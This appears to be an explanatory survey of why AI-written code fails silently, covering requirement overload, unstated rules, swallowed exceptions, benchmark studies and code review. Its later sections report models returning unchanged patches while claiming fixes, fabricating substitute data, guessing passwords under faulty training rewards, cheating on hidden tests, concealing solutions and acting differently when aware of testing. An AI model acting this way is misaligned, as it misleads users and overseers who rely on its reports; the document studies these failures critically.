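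Prompts with more requirements are usually longer, so the effects of length and number of requirements are easy to confuse. Wang and Sun kept the length fixed and varied how many changing values a model had to track, in an experiment that Kutomanov also describes. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right with two values and right less than 5% of the time with 46. Having more to track can therefore cause failures even when the length stays the same.

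Current models are good at finding a fact in a long text when a question points to it. In a second experiment by Eliav, each of the five models answered at least 98% of such questions correctly with up to about 64,000 tokens of text, and accuracy dropped only with longer texts. This may not carry over to code, because a model writing a program has to apply each requirement in the right place without a question pointing to it.

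### Requirements that involve several components

Some requirements depend on code in several parts of a program. The refund limit needs a stored record of earlier refunds and a check in every function that can send money. If an administrator's screen calls the payment service directly, a correct check in the main refund function is not enough.

In *On the Impact of Requirement Smells in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 wrote simple games from lists of clear requirements. In a dice game, the rules for scoring and for ending the game belonged in the same function, and the models sometimes implemented only part of them. The study did not separately test the effect of putting several rules in one function, so the order of the requirements or the supplied code skeleton may have caused the omissions.

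*RealBench* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 61 complete Python projects published after December 2024. Each model received a description of the project and diagrams listing its modules, classes and functions. Its code was then run against a human-verified set of tests, about 50 per project. The best model passed 19.4% of the tests on average. The newest models in the study date from May 2025, so current tools should do better.

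The generated code often left out things that the diagrams listed. One project was supposed to audit the contents of a database, but its code only created, deleted and cleaned up collections of data. In another, a navigation class had all its methods, but several contained only `pass`. A third lacked the specified function `directory_to_markdown` and contained three functions that the design did not mention. Two of those built and wrote a markdown file, which may have been part of the missing function's work, so a missing name does not always mean that all the behaviour is missing.

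Li and colleagues suggest that long prompts hide the main goal and that models struggle when several components have to work together, but they did not test these explanations directly. In their experiments on projects of more than 2,000 lines, models completed 64% of the specified classes, functions and methods when they wrote everything in one output and 78% when they wrote one file at a time. The share of tests passed rose from 5.8% to 13.4%.

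For the smallest projects, writing one file at a time produced more of the required parts, raising completion from 66% to 96%, but the share of tests passed fell from 25.5% to 21.8%. The comparison also cannot separate the two explanations, because it changed both the length of each output and the number of components in it.

### Stopping once the main path works

Another possible cause is that a model stops once the ordinary case works. Version C fits this description. A developer or an agent that tries one refund of 20 euros sees the right amount arrive and the right entry in the records, and has no reason from that result to do more work.

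The direct evidence is slight. *TraceDev* (2026) gives an example in which ChatDev, a system of cooperating agents, wrote a program from a description of a task in a tourism application. The code followed the main sequence of steps but did not cover all the stated requirements. The paper attributes this to the lack of links between individual requirements and the code that implements them. This single example does not show when or why the agents stopped.

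The results on style rules also fit this idea. As Harada and colleagues added rules, the share of programs that passed the basic task's tests stayed roughly stable, while the share that also followed every rule fell sharply. But the models wrote each program in one go, without running it, so a successful run of the main path cannot have prompted them to stop. A better experiment would record which requirements an agent's code meets after its first successful run, and whether the agent then adds the rest.

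### Failures in complete applications

In *Toward Functional and Non-Functional Evaluation of Application-Level Code Generation*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how models fail when writing an entire application. They chose 38 established Python projects, wrote a short description of each and supplied the names of the modules the tests would use. Sixteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, wrote each application in a single pass. None passed more than 45% of the functional tests.

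Pan and colleagues assigned each failure to one main category. In 17.2% of failures, the test system could not build, import or load the code. The other 82.8% were programs that ran but did not behave as required, and programs that failed on quality attributes other than function, for instance by crashing on unusual input or running too long.

The 82.8% is not a rate of omissions, because that group also includes other errors and some omissions fall into the 17.2%. One program in the larger group converted certain formatting tags to plain text when it was supposed to leave them alone. In the smaller group, a generated version of the task-scheduling library Celery imported one of its own modules that the model had never written, so the tests could not start.

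Some of the failures may also reflect gaps in the request, because the tests checked documented behaviour of the original project that the short descriptions might not mention. Clarifying the descriptions raised GPT-5.2's score from 42% to 50%, but just paraphrasing them raised it to 49%, so the wording may have mattered as much as the added clarity.

The models also could not run and repair their code. An agent that can do so would probably fix many of the import failures, as with invented packages. There would then be fewer failures overall, and a larger share of them would be in programs that run.

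### Error handling in AI-assisted changes

In a 2025 analysis by CodeRabbit, a company that sells automated code review, gaps in error and exception handling were nearly twice as common in AI-assisted code changes as in human ones. CodeRabbit examined 470 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a codebase, from open-source projects on GitHub. As Help Net Security's *AI code looks fine until the review starts* reports, 320 were labelled as AI-assisted, and CodeRabbit treated the other 150 as human work. The AI-assisted pull requests averaged 10.8 findings each, compared with 6.5 for the human ones.

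CodeRabbit has a commercial interest in showing that AI-written code needs review. Automated tools produced the findings, so the counts include false positives and omit problems the tools missed. Some of the "human" changes may contain unlabelled AI-written code. The comparison counts findings per pull request, not per line, so the AI-assisted changes would score worse if they were simply larger. Differences in projects, developers or task difficulty could also contribute. The comparison therefore cannot show that using AI caused the gaps or that anyone had asked for the missing error handling.

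The result is compatible with the finding by Zhu and colleagues that models add too many defensive checks, because a function can check for an input that never occurs and still do nothing when a payment fails.

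## Requirements that nobody stated

Code can also lack a rule because the request never included it. A program has to do something in every situation it can reach, and when the request doesn't specify what that is, the model's choice becomes the program's behaviour. Software engineers call such a request underspecified.

Suppose a developer asks for "a function that refunds an order" without saying whether the shop allows partial refunds. The model could write `refund(order)`, which returns everything the customer paid, or `refund(order, amount)`, which returns any sum up to that. If the shop refunds item by item and the model writes the first version, a customer who sends back one 20-euro item from a 100-euro order receives 100 euros. If the shop allows only full refunds, the second version lets clerks issue partial ones anyway. Both versions look finished, and nothing in the code shows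 that the model chose the refund policy itself.

Small error rates compound, as they do with stated requirements. If a model makes five independent guesses per program and each is right 80% of the time, all five will be right in only about a third of programs.

### Why a guess leaves no mark

One way to look for guesses is to give the model the same request several times and see whether the programs differ. *ClarifyGPT* (2023), an early method of this kind, runs the generated programs on the same inputs and asks the user a question if their outputs differ.

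Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, found that when a task description is flawed, the programs a model writes for it often agree on the same wrong reading. They took 378 short Python tasks, along with versions rewritten to be ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, and had each of three models write ten programs per task. In 23% to 55% of the rewritten tasks, depending on the model and the kind of flaw, all ten programs behaved identically and were wrong. This also happened in at least 10% of the original tasks. One of those asked for the maximum value in a list of whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently returned the largest number, but the tests expected the largest whole number.

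Ten matching programs are weak evidence that a model will always read a task the same way. If it would choose another reading 25% of the time, ten samples have a 5.6% chance of missing it (0.75^10). To be 95% sure of catching a reading that appears 1% of the time, a developer would need about 300 samples per task. On competition problems, the rewriting made almost no difference to how often the models agreed on a wrong answer. Those descriptions still included sample inputs and outputs, which may have made clear what the text didn't specify.

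### Writing the rules down first

The obvious remedy is to state the rules before the model starts. In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, Onagh and Nayebi (2026) tested how much this helps. Their 72 participants, who had all taken a course in requirements engineering, each solved one of two Python tasks with the free version of ChatGPT-4o. One task was to suggest free meeting times from a day's calendar, and the other was to decide whether limited resources could satisfy a set of requests. The descriptions deliberately left some rules unspecified. For instance, the meeting task mentioned "typical working hours" without saying what they were.

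A third of the participants went straight to prompting. Another third first filled in a light template with the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions. The rest filled in a full template, which also asked for invariants (properties that must hold on every run), negative requirements (things the program must never do), edge cases and tie-breaking rules. All participants wrote at least five tests and confirmed that their code passed them. Onagh and Nayebi then ran 33 hidden tests on each submission.

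| Average result | No template | Light template | Full template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests failed, out of 33 | 21.5 | 19.7 | 11.4 |
| Share of invariant tests failed | 93% | 85% | 31% |
| Share of unsupported-assumption tests failed | 58% | 50% | 24% |
| Share of constraint tests failed | 76% | 71% | 51% |
| Share of edge-case tests failed | 48% | 48% | 31% |

The light template reduced failures by 8.7% compared with no template, and the full template reduced them by 47.2%. The full template also cut invariant violations by 66.1% and unsupported assumptions by 59.5%. Even so, only one of the 72 submissions passed all 33 tests.

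The size of the benefit is less certain than these averages suggest. The three groups differ clearly in a direct comparison (p < 0.001). An adjusted model estimates about half as many failures with the full template as with no template. However, the 95% interval ranges from 7% to 76% fewer failures, and the result is not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Onagh and Nayebi also examined which parts of a specification were most useful. Functional requirements ranked highest, multiplying the odds of passing a test by 2.80. But the group averages give the same ratio between the full and light templates, so this figure probably reflects the whole template rather than one heading. Acceptance criteria were associated with lower odds of passing, probably because the full template had no heading for them.

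The hidden tests were based partly on rules that Onagh and Nayebi considered plausible, and the participants did not know those rules either. The full template therefore worked by making a person decide each question, and the person's decisions matched the researchers' more often than the model's did. The template's headings also resembled the categories of hidden tests, which may have steered participants towards what the tests covered. The benefit could be larger in a real project, where the person filling in the template may know the actual rules.

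It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from the written specification and how much from the thinking that went into it. Participants with the full template mentioned only 60% of their specified items in their prompts. Those who reused more of their specification had fewer failures, but the difference was not significant after adjustment.

ChatGPT-4o is an old model, and the tasks were much smaller than production software. A newer model would probably handle unstated edge cases better, but someone would still have to specify whether a particular shop allows partial refunds.

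### A later change, and how people judged the code

After the first submission, each participant received one new rule, either that meetings could no longer start after 15:00 on Fridays or that at least one resource had to stay unallocated. Eight of the 72 revised programs failed tests they had passed before: two from the group without a template, two from the light-template group and four from the full-template group.

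Onagh and Nayebi conclude that explicit specifications make such damage less severe. Their reported averages imply that affected programs lost about 4.5 tests each with the light template and one with the full template. But affected programs written without any template also lost about one test each, so the conclusion depends on two light-template submissions.

The participants also predicted what share of the hidden tests their code would pass. Those without a template overestimated the pass rate by about 23 percentage points, both before and after the change. In the first round, they expected to pass about 57% of the tests and passed 35%. Those with the full template underestimated their pass rate by 22 points at first and by 18 after the change. The light-template group overestimated it by 6 points at first and underestimated it by 17 after the change.

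The full template therefore did not make people's estimates more accurate, but it shifted their error from trusting broken code to doubting working code. That is probably still an improvement, since spending some time on unnecessary checks is better than risking the release of broken code. One likely reason for the shift is that listing invariants and edge cases gives the list's author specific things to worry about.

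### Vague wording and missing facts

Poor wording seems to do less harm than missing rules. *On the Impact of Requirement Smells in LLM-Based Code Generation*, the September 2026 experiment with simple games, tested this by adding flaws to clear requirements. For example, the word "sufficient" replaced the number of points needed to win, and the passive voice hid who makes a decision. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 wrote each of four games from five versions of its requirements, which ranged from no flaws to flaws in more than half of the requirements.

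Pass rates mostly fell as the number of flaws in the requirements increased. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 64% to 53% on Snake, and GPT-4o fell from 72.5% to 57.5% on the card game Scopa. But both models stayed at about 90% on Arkanoid, a brick-breaking game. Even when the requirements had no flaws, GPT-4o passed only 71% of the Snake tests.

None of the correlations was significant after correction, but with only five versions per game, none could have been. Even a perfectly steady decline gives a p-value of 0.0167, above the corrected threshold of 0.0033. The experiment therefore cannot show that wording is harmless. It also used well-known games, whose rules a model can often fill in from its training data.

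### Letting the model ask

A model could instead ask about whatever the request leaves open. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) shortened 500 reports of software problems and found that, by default, models usually went ahead without asking anything. When the prompt required them to ask, success rose by up to 74% compared with the shortened reports alone.

Models often ask too few questions even when told to ask about anything ambiguous. In *ClarifyCodeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models this instruction after deleting one to three details from each of 419 programming problems. The problems needed 1.65 questions on average. GPT-5 asked 0.70 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 0.29, which fell to 0.24 when it could reason at length first. Some of the resulting errors came from dropping a stated requirement rather than from missing information. For example, one problem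 asked for the shortest palindrome that begins with a given string. After the researchers deleted the example in which `ABC` becomes `ABCBA`, a model's code produced `ABCCBA`, even though the word "shortest" was still in the request.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *CONTRA* that the newer GPT-5.5, run at low reasoning effort, asked only 15% of the needed questions on the same problems. Their method first has the model list many possible questions, each with two plausible answers. It discards questions that are irrelevant or that the request already answers. For each remaining question, the model writes three programs for each answer and runs all six on the same inputs. The method keeps the question if, on at least one input, most programs in each group produce the same output and that output differs between the two groups.

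In the refund example, the question "May a clerk refund part of an order?" would pass this check because the two answers lead to different payments, while a question about a variable's name would not. The method raised the share of needed questions that GPT-5.5 asked to 37%, and half of the questions it asked were needed. The model still missed most of the gaps, even in short problems.

Some gaps in the requirements become visible only during the work. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, built 300 coding and database tasks, each with three to five pieces of information missing, ambiguous or contradictory. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 uncovered 61% of these gaps when it could explore the database and 11% when it had only the task description. Across all tasks, four models solved 75% to 89% with complete information and 4% to 24% when they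 had to decide what to ask. The drop is large partly because the researchers kept only tasks that models could rarely solve without asking.

OpenAI's models rarely detected that anything was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes stated in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway, so a guess can be visible in the reasoning even if it isn't in the code. When Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model by rewarding relevant questions and penalising irrelevant ones, it asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also helped with software tasks, and vice versa.

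The best evidence on how much clarifying questions help in realistic projects comes from *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It based 100 tasks on real jobs from the freelance site Upwork, each worth at least 4,000 dollars, and had a second model play the client. GPT-5.6 Luna delivered software that passed every test in 6% of tasks when it had no contact with the client, 49% after it asked questions, and 75% when it had the complete requirements from the start. Asking questions therefore closed about 60% of the gap between having no contact and having complete requirements, but a quarter of the tasks failed even with complete requirements.

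The shortfall came largely from stopping too early. The nine models in the study could ask as many questions as they liked, but on average they stopped when the client had fully explained only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements. When Luna could also question the client while coding, its success rate dropped from 49% to 26%. Li and colleagues suggest that the model confused its earlier assumptions with the client's later answers. This is consistent with the finding that exploration reveals gaps, because the models could inspect the project's files before they started coding. An agent should probably explore the project first, then question the client before writing code.

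### Does a complete specification cost as much as the code?

The evidence does not suggest that a specification must settle every behaviour. A common objection is that a description that complete is already a program, so writing it saves nothing. This is true, but many choices make no difference to the user and can be left out, and a single sentence can settle many lines of code. For example, "Total refunds on an order never exceed what the customer paid" applies to every function that can send money, including functions that nobody has written yet.

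A few well-chosen questions may recover much of the missing information. In *Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026), removing details from software problem reports cut an agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%. A small model trained to ask relevant, answerable questions raised it to 36.8% with three questions per report. GPT-5 did about as well with five. Beyond a certain point, more questions did not help or made results worse, because users could not answer them or the answers added irrelevant text. Real users would spend more time on the questions than the simulated user in this study, which answered at once and without complaint.

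The objection is stronger for requirements the client has not thought of yet. In the Upwork conversations behind SWE-Clar, an average of 69% of the requirements missing from the original request came up in the first quarter of the conversation. The rest came up later, so a specification written at the start could not have included them.

Whether a model should ask about a missing requirement depends on how likely it is to guess wrong and how much work a mistake would cause. If it has a 20% chance of getting the refund policy wrong and a mistake takes two hours to repair, guessing loses an average of 24 minutes, much more than the time it takes to answer a question. For a script that someone will run once and throw away, guessing often takes less time than asking.

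### Who is at fault when nobody wrote the rule?

A test can count code as wrong when the code only follows a different reading of the request. Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned the largest number from a mixed list, which is at least as natural a reading as returning the largest whole number. The benchmark counts this as the model's failure, but the description was at fault. Some of the failures that Onagh and Nayebi counted may be similar, since a participant could reasonably have chosen different working hours from those in the tests.

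It is fairer to judge the code by what a competent developer would have done with the same request. That developer would know without being told that a shop must never refund more than the customer paid, so code that allows it is defective even if the request doesn't mention the rule. But the shop decides whether clerks may refund part of an order, and even a skilled developer can't infer that decision. The person who made the request left that rule out, but a competent developer would have asked about it or at least mentioned what they had assumed.

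Reading a stated assumption takes the requester very little effort. *AssumptionMiner* (2026) describes a system in which the model lists its assumptions along with the code, in six categories including error handling, data format and security. For the refund function, the list might say "refunds always cover the full order". The shop can then correct the rule before a customer receives too much money. If the shop reads the line and accepts it, it has made the decision itself.

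## Wrong code that runs without an error

A silent failure is wrong behaviour that produces no crash, error message or failed test. A missing refund limit or a wrongly guessed policy often fails this way, because neither stops the program. Code can also fail silently by suppressing an error that would otherwise have warned somebody. Version D of the refund function does this:

```python
def refund(order, amount):
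    try:
        payments.send_refund(order.id, amount)
    except Exception:
        pass
    order.status = "refunded"
    return True
```

If the payment service rejects the request or doesn't answer, `send_refund` raises an exception, which is Python's signal that something went wrong. The `except` line catches the exception and `pass` discards it. The function then marks the order as refunded and returns `True`. If clerks enter 30 refunds while the service is down, the shop's records will show 30 refunds, but no customer will have received any money. A test with a simulated service that always answers would pass.

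Version D combines a swallowed exception with a report of success for work that never happened. Two other forms are common:

| Form | Example | Effect in the refund function |
|---|---|---|
| Swallowed exception | `except Exception: pass` | The program carries on after a failed payment |
| Success reported without the work | `return True` | The clerk's screen shows a refund that never took place |
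| Default value in place of missing data | `earlier = refunds.get(order.id, 0)` | An order whose refund history failed to load appears to have no earlier refunds |
| Removed safety check | Deleting `if earlier + amount > order.paid: raise RefundError` | A customer can receive more than they paid |

Most of these lines are harmless in other places. A shop can reasonably ignore a failure to send a thank-you email, and zero is the right default for an order that has never had a refund. The same code is wrong when it treats an unknown value as zero or empty, or a failed operation as successful.

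### A crash replaced by an empty result

Whether a failure is silent depends on which checks someone runs. *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, a December 2025 post by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a failed repair to Vendetect, the company's tool for finding code copied from one project into another. A developer who suspected that someone had copied his code ran the tool, and it crashed. He asked for help from Claude, which attributed the crash to a function that calls itself repeatedly, something that can exhaust memory in Python, and submitted a long rewrite with a detailed explanation.

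The engineer who wrote Vendetect reviewed the change and at first found the explanation plausible. The tool no longer crashed, but it also produced no output. An empty result is especially misleading in a tool that looks for copied code, because a user could take it to mean that nobody had copied anything.

Claude's change removed the symptom but broke a function that had worked, since its inputs never made it call itself more than a few times. The underlying problem was that the developer's project contained two files whose names differed only in capitalisation, which his Mac's file system treated as the same name. Git, the version-control program that Vendetect relies on, had correctly reported this as an error.

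Vendetect's unit tests, which check individual parts of the program, failed when the engineer ran them. Someone who checked only whether the program still crashed, as the developer who reported the problem might have done, would not have noticed that the code was wrong.

Translating code can also change what it does without hiding any error. Trail of Bits asked Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 to translate a C function that adds one to an integer into Python. All three wrote `return n + 1`. C does not define the result when the sum is too large for the integer type, whereas Python returns the larger number. None of the models mentioned this difference, which matters if another part of the program relies on what the C version did at that limit.

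### Patches that pass the existing tests

An existing test suite often gives the same result whether or not a bug has been fixed. In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o and two smaller models, Ministral3 and Qwen3-Coder, on 212 small changes that developers had made to eight open-source C projects. Of these changes, 187 fixed bugs and 25 added features. Each model had one attempt at each change, using the affected file and the developer's description of the change, and could not run the code.

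The researchers could run the projects' own tests on 157 of the changes, and GPT-4o's code passed on 124 of them. Two doctoral students then compared every patch with the developer's version and traced what it did on inputs that triggered the bug. In the seven projects that had tests, they judged 60 of GPT-4o's patches correct, so at least 64 of the 124 passing patches, just over half, were wrong. The same calculation gives at least 54 of 84 for Ministral3 and 34 of 77 for Qwen3-Coder.

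The gap was widest in FFmpeg, a large project for processing audio and video. All 56 GPT-4o patches that the researchers could test passed, but the students judged only 10 of the model's 75 FFmpeg patches correct. Chong and colleagues explain that developers often fix a bug without adding a test for it, so no test in the suite would fail if the bug remained.

In 76 of GPT-4o's 143 incorrect patches, the model attempted the task but got it wrong. Another 29 used undeclared names and would not compile, so their failure was visible. In 14 patches, the model fixed the problem in some of the necessary places but not all. One of these was supposed to stop a memory leak in two places but stopped it in only one. Another nine patches deleted code unrelated to the task.

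The remaining 15 were empty patches, in which the model returned the original code unchanged. An empty patch passes every test that the old code passed. In one case, GPT-4o was supposed to prevent a crash in three functions of a data-structure library. It changed none of them but wrote that it had fixed the problem. Qwen3-Coder produced 47 empty patches and Ministral3 produced 26.

Poor instructions may explain some of the wrong patches. One prompt gave only the function's name and the description "Fix a use after free", a type of memory error. The models are also old or small. An agent that could reproduce the bug would probably notice that an empty patch had not fixed it.

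Somewhat newer models that can run code still produce partial fixes. In *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 900 attempts by GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro to solve tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They examined 243 failures by hand and found that the models often fixed only part of a problem or rewrote code destructively. The hidden tests that exposed these failures also rejected some correct patches, so not all 243 were the models' fault.

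### Security flaws that ordinary tests do not trigger

A program with a security flaw usually works correctly for honest users, and most tests imitate them. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) uses "silent failure" in a narrower sense, to mean a patch that passes the functional checks but still contains a security weakness. The study tested seven agent frameworks, all running the small model GPT-4o-mini, on 150 Python tasks from two security datasets, SecurityEval and CVEfixes. It analyzed 1,030 runs, after excluding 20 that crashed, timed out or produced incomplete code.

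Each patch had to be valid Python, then pass the available functional checks, which covered imports, structure and any tests that came with the task. Patches that passed went through a scanner for known insecure patterns and a scoring system that adds points when, for example, outside input and a dangerous operation appear in the same patch. These two steps flagged 252 patches. Manual review confirmed 170 as silent failures and dismissed the other 82 as false alarms.

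In 82 of the confirmed cases, the agent left out a protection the task needed. In 52, the repair added a new weakness, and in 36 the agent attempted a defence that an attacker could get around. In one task, a program built a system command from outside input, which would let an attacker insert their own commands. The agent limited the input's length and renamed some variables but kept the dangerous call. The patch passed its tests because they used only harmless inputs.

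By the study's definition, the syntax and functional checks missed all 170. In the frameworks that had reviewing agents, those agents rarely flagged the flaw. In one case, the planning agent didn't mention that users should be able to open files only inside a certain folder. The coding agent followed the plan, and the reviewing agent approved the code after checking that it was functionally complete.

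The 170 cases are 16.5% of runs, but that is not an estimate of how often agents write insecure code. Bai and colleagues chose later tasks to find more examples of particular flaws, which could raise the figure. The scanner and the scoring system miss some flaws, which lowers it. The study does not cover failures outside security, such as version D's lost payments.

On 26 tasks, at least three frameworks produced silent failures with the same type of weakness, accounting for 107 of the 170 silent failures. Changing the software around the model may therefore do little to prevent such flaws. However, the frameworks also shared the same tasks and prompts, so the study cannot separate their influence from the model's.

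### The missing-column test

Jamie Twiss, who runs a company that builds risk models for lenders, argued in *IEEE Spectrum* in January 2026 that newer models were failing silently more often. He wrote a Python program that added one to each value in a column called `index_value`, which did not exist in the data. He gave the error message to nine versions of ChatGPT, ten times each, and asked for corrected code without commentary. No change to the code could supply the missing data, so a useful answer would have pointed this out or helped him investigate.

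GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 usually gave such an answer. GPT-5 instead took the row numbers and added one to them, in all ten trials. Its code amounted to this:

```python
df["new_column"] = df.index + 1
```

The program now ran and filled the new column with numbers, but they had nothing to do with the missing data.

Twiss suspected that the cause was training on user feedback. If a developer accepts a suggestion and the code runs, the company that makes the model can treat this as a sign of success. But inexperienced programmers may accept code that runs without noticing that its results are meaningless. Training on their choices would reward models for avoiding errors by any means, including faking data and removing safety checks. Twiss presented this as an educated guess and had no inside knowledge of how the companies trained their models.

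The test is weak evidence of a general trend. It used a single task, and its detailed results cover only OpenAI's models. Twiss wrote that Anthropic's models showed a similar pattern but gave no counts for them. Nobody appears to have published an independent replication.

The test's design may also have encouraged the bad answer. Asking for code without commentary ruled out the simplest useful response, saying that the column was missing. The column's name also resembles `index`, the usual name for row numbers in pandas, the Python library the program used, so GPT-5's guess was less arbitrary than it looks, though it should not have guessed silently. A stronger test would use a name with no obvious substitute, such as `amount_paid`, and let the model explain its answer.

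### How training on tests could favour silent failures

Automatic tests could create the same incentive as careless users. In reinforcement learning on code, a model writes several solutions to a task, tests score them, and training makes the model more likely to write the kinds that score higher. If the tests check too little, a wrong solution that runs can score as high as a correct one, and training then rewards both equally.

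In a hypothetical task, a program must produce a sales table, but one input file lacks the price column. The test checks only that the program finishes and writes a table. Of ten attempts, two find the prices in another file, three fill the column with zeros, and five stop with a clear error message. The five that stop fail the test, and the other five pass. If training eliminates the failing kind of solution and preserves the ratio between the two passing kinds, 40% of the model's solutions will be correct and 60% will fill the column with zeros.

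Training has raised the pass rate from 50% to 100% and doubled the share of correct solutions, but it has also doubled the share of silent failures, from 30% to 60%, and the clear error messages have disappeared. A test that checked a single price in the table would have penalised the zeros. Training on tests can therefore make silent failures more or less common, depending on what the tests check.

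Tests this weak occur in practice. A 2025 York University study of SWE-bench, the source of SWE-bench Verified, found that 31% of the patches had been counted as correct because the tests were incomplete (cited in lecture slides by Jackson, 2026). The study used GPT-4-era models and concerned a benchmark, not training.

More direct evidence about training comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the September safety report for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. In some computer-use training tasks, the model faced a login screen but had no password. These tasks rewarded guessing common passwords, and in a separate test the model also guessed passwords in settings outside this training. Anthropic later audited its computer-use training environments and found that about half rewarded shortcuts or left room for them. It removed those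 environments from future training until it could improve them.

These tasks show that a current model's training can include faulty rewards, and that the resulting habits can spread to new situations. They were not mainly coding tasks, so they do not show that training taught any model to swallow exceptions or invent default values.

### Is the problem growing or shrinking?

False reports of success have become rarer in Anthropic's models, but no study has tracked silent failures in code as a whole. For its September report, Anthropic used another model to search training episodes for final summaries that contradicted what the model had done. On a shared set of tasks, the rate was 0.59% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. The search flagged only clear-cut cases, so the true rates are probably higher. In simulated work sessions, Mythos 5.1 also falsely claimed to have finished or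 verified a task less often than earlier models did.

Successful cheating also fell, with Mythos 5.1 earning a reward by obtaining answers or hidden tests from outside the task in about 0.06% of episodes on a large group of coding tasks, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models. Attempts were far more common than successes. On tasks also used with other recent models, Mythos 5.1 was flagged for trying in roughly 20% of episodes, the lowest rate among them.

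The measured rate of dishonest code summaries depends heavily on the test. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a consultancy's summary of an earlier Anthropic report, gives rates of 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 4.6% for Fable 5. But in the training episodes that Anthropic searched, Sonnet 4.6's summaries contradicted its work only 0.46% of the time. The test behind the 65.2% figure was probably designed to provoke dishonest summaries, and the 0.46% figure comes from training episodes, so neither measures how often users receive one.

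*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an outside test of a newer model, with more mixed results. On tasks that tempt models to cheat, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in about 30%. In some of the runs where Fable 5.2 cheated, however, it described its solution using slightly different numbers from those in its code, which concealed what the solution did. The post concludes that the two models lie and overstate their results about equally often. It presents its findings as tentative and covers only a few days' work.

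Some of the improvement may also depend on the model recognising a test. When peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, Fable 5.2's cheating rate on one task fell from 34% to 7%. With the same line, Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic's own analysis found that awareness of being tested had influenced a choice in 43% of the simulated sessions with Mythos 5.2, up from 35% with Mythos 5.1. The company gave little indication of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, so it is unclear how far the results apply to ordinary use.

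Measures of honesty also miss bugs that the model didn't detect. If a model reports success without having detected a bug, the report is not a lie, but the user still receives code that fails silently. A fall in dishonest reports therefore doesn't imply an equal fall in silent failures.

Silent failures can also seem to become more common while their rate is falling. If 20% of a model's programs crash and 10% fail silently, a third of its failures are silent. If 2% of its successor's programs crash and 6% fail silently, silent failures are rarer but make up three quarters of all failures. Their number would still rise if developers generated more than about 1.7 times as many programs.

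## Why human reviewers miss these errors

A silent failure gives no warning, so someone has to find it by reading the code. On most teams, that job falls to the developer who reviews a pull request before the team merges it. A common argument holds that this safeguard works poorly for generated code. It rests on four claims:

1. Reviewers treat tidy, readable code as a sign that the code is correct.
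2. Generated code looks tidy whether or not it is correct.
3. Reviewers check the code in front of them more thoroughly than they look for code that is missing.
4. Models produce so many changes that reviewers have less time for each one.

If all four are true, reviewers will approve many faulty changes and overlook omissions most often. There is reasonable evidence that people rely too much on automated systems and that reviewers now have more to read. The evidence about tidy code is weaker, and studies disagree on whether people overlook omissions more than other errors.

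### Code that looks right

The software engineering researcher Diomidis Spinellis argues in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (2026) that reviewers may approve generated code because they mistakenly believe they understand it. A programmer who changes unfamiliar code by hand has to understand it first, or the change will probably not work, but a reviewer can approve a generated change that already passes the automatic tests without understanding it. Spinellis cites research on the "illusion of explanatory depth", which found that people overestimate how well they understand devices such as can openers and sewing machines. He suggests that the same may be true of algorithms and software designs.

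The essay contains no data on code review, but some experiments with programmers are consistent with its argument. Without a detailed template, participants in Onagh and Nayebi's specification experiment overestimated how many hidden tests their code would pass. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Perry and colleagues in which 47 people worked on security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident that it was secure.

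Reviewers can also misjudge how well they understand human-written code, since they didn't write that either. But a human author usually had to understand the code well enough to make it work. With a generated change, it is possible that nobody understood the code before it reached the reviewer.

Spinellis also argues that faults in generated code are harder to see than human mistakes. Human mistakes often come from a slip or a fixed idea, which a second person who thinks differently may notice. A model writes probable continuations, so its faulty code tends to resemble correct code. In the failed repair to Vendetect, for example, the tool's author at first found Claude's wrong explanation plausible.

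A tidy appearance is evidence of correctness only if correct changes look tidy more often than faulty ones. Suppose that 20% of all changes contain a fault and that, among human-written changes, 90% of the correct ones and 50% of the faulty ones look tidy. A tidy change then has a 12% chance of being faulty, so tidiness is useful evidence. If a model's changes look tidy 95% of the time when they are correct and 90% of the time when they are faulty, a tidy change has a 19% chance of being faulty, barely below the 20% for all changes. A reviewer who has learned from human-written code to check tidy changes less carefully would check the model's changes too lightly.

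Those percentages are invented, and generated code is not always tidy. The over-edited repairs described earlier were longer than necessary, and CodeRabbit's tools found more problems in AI-assisted pull requests than in human ones.

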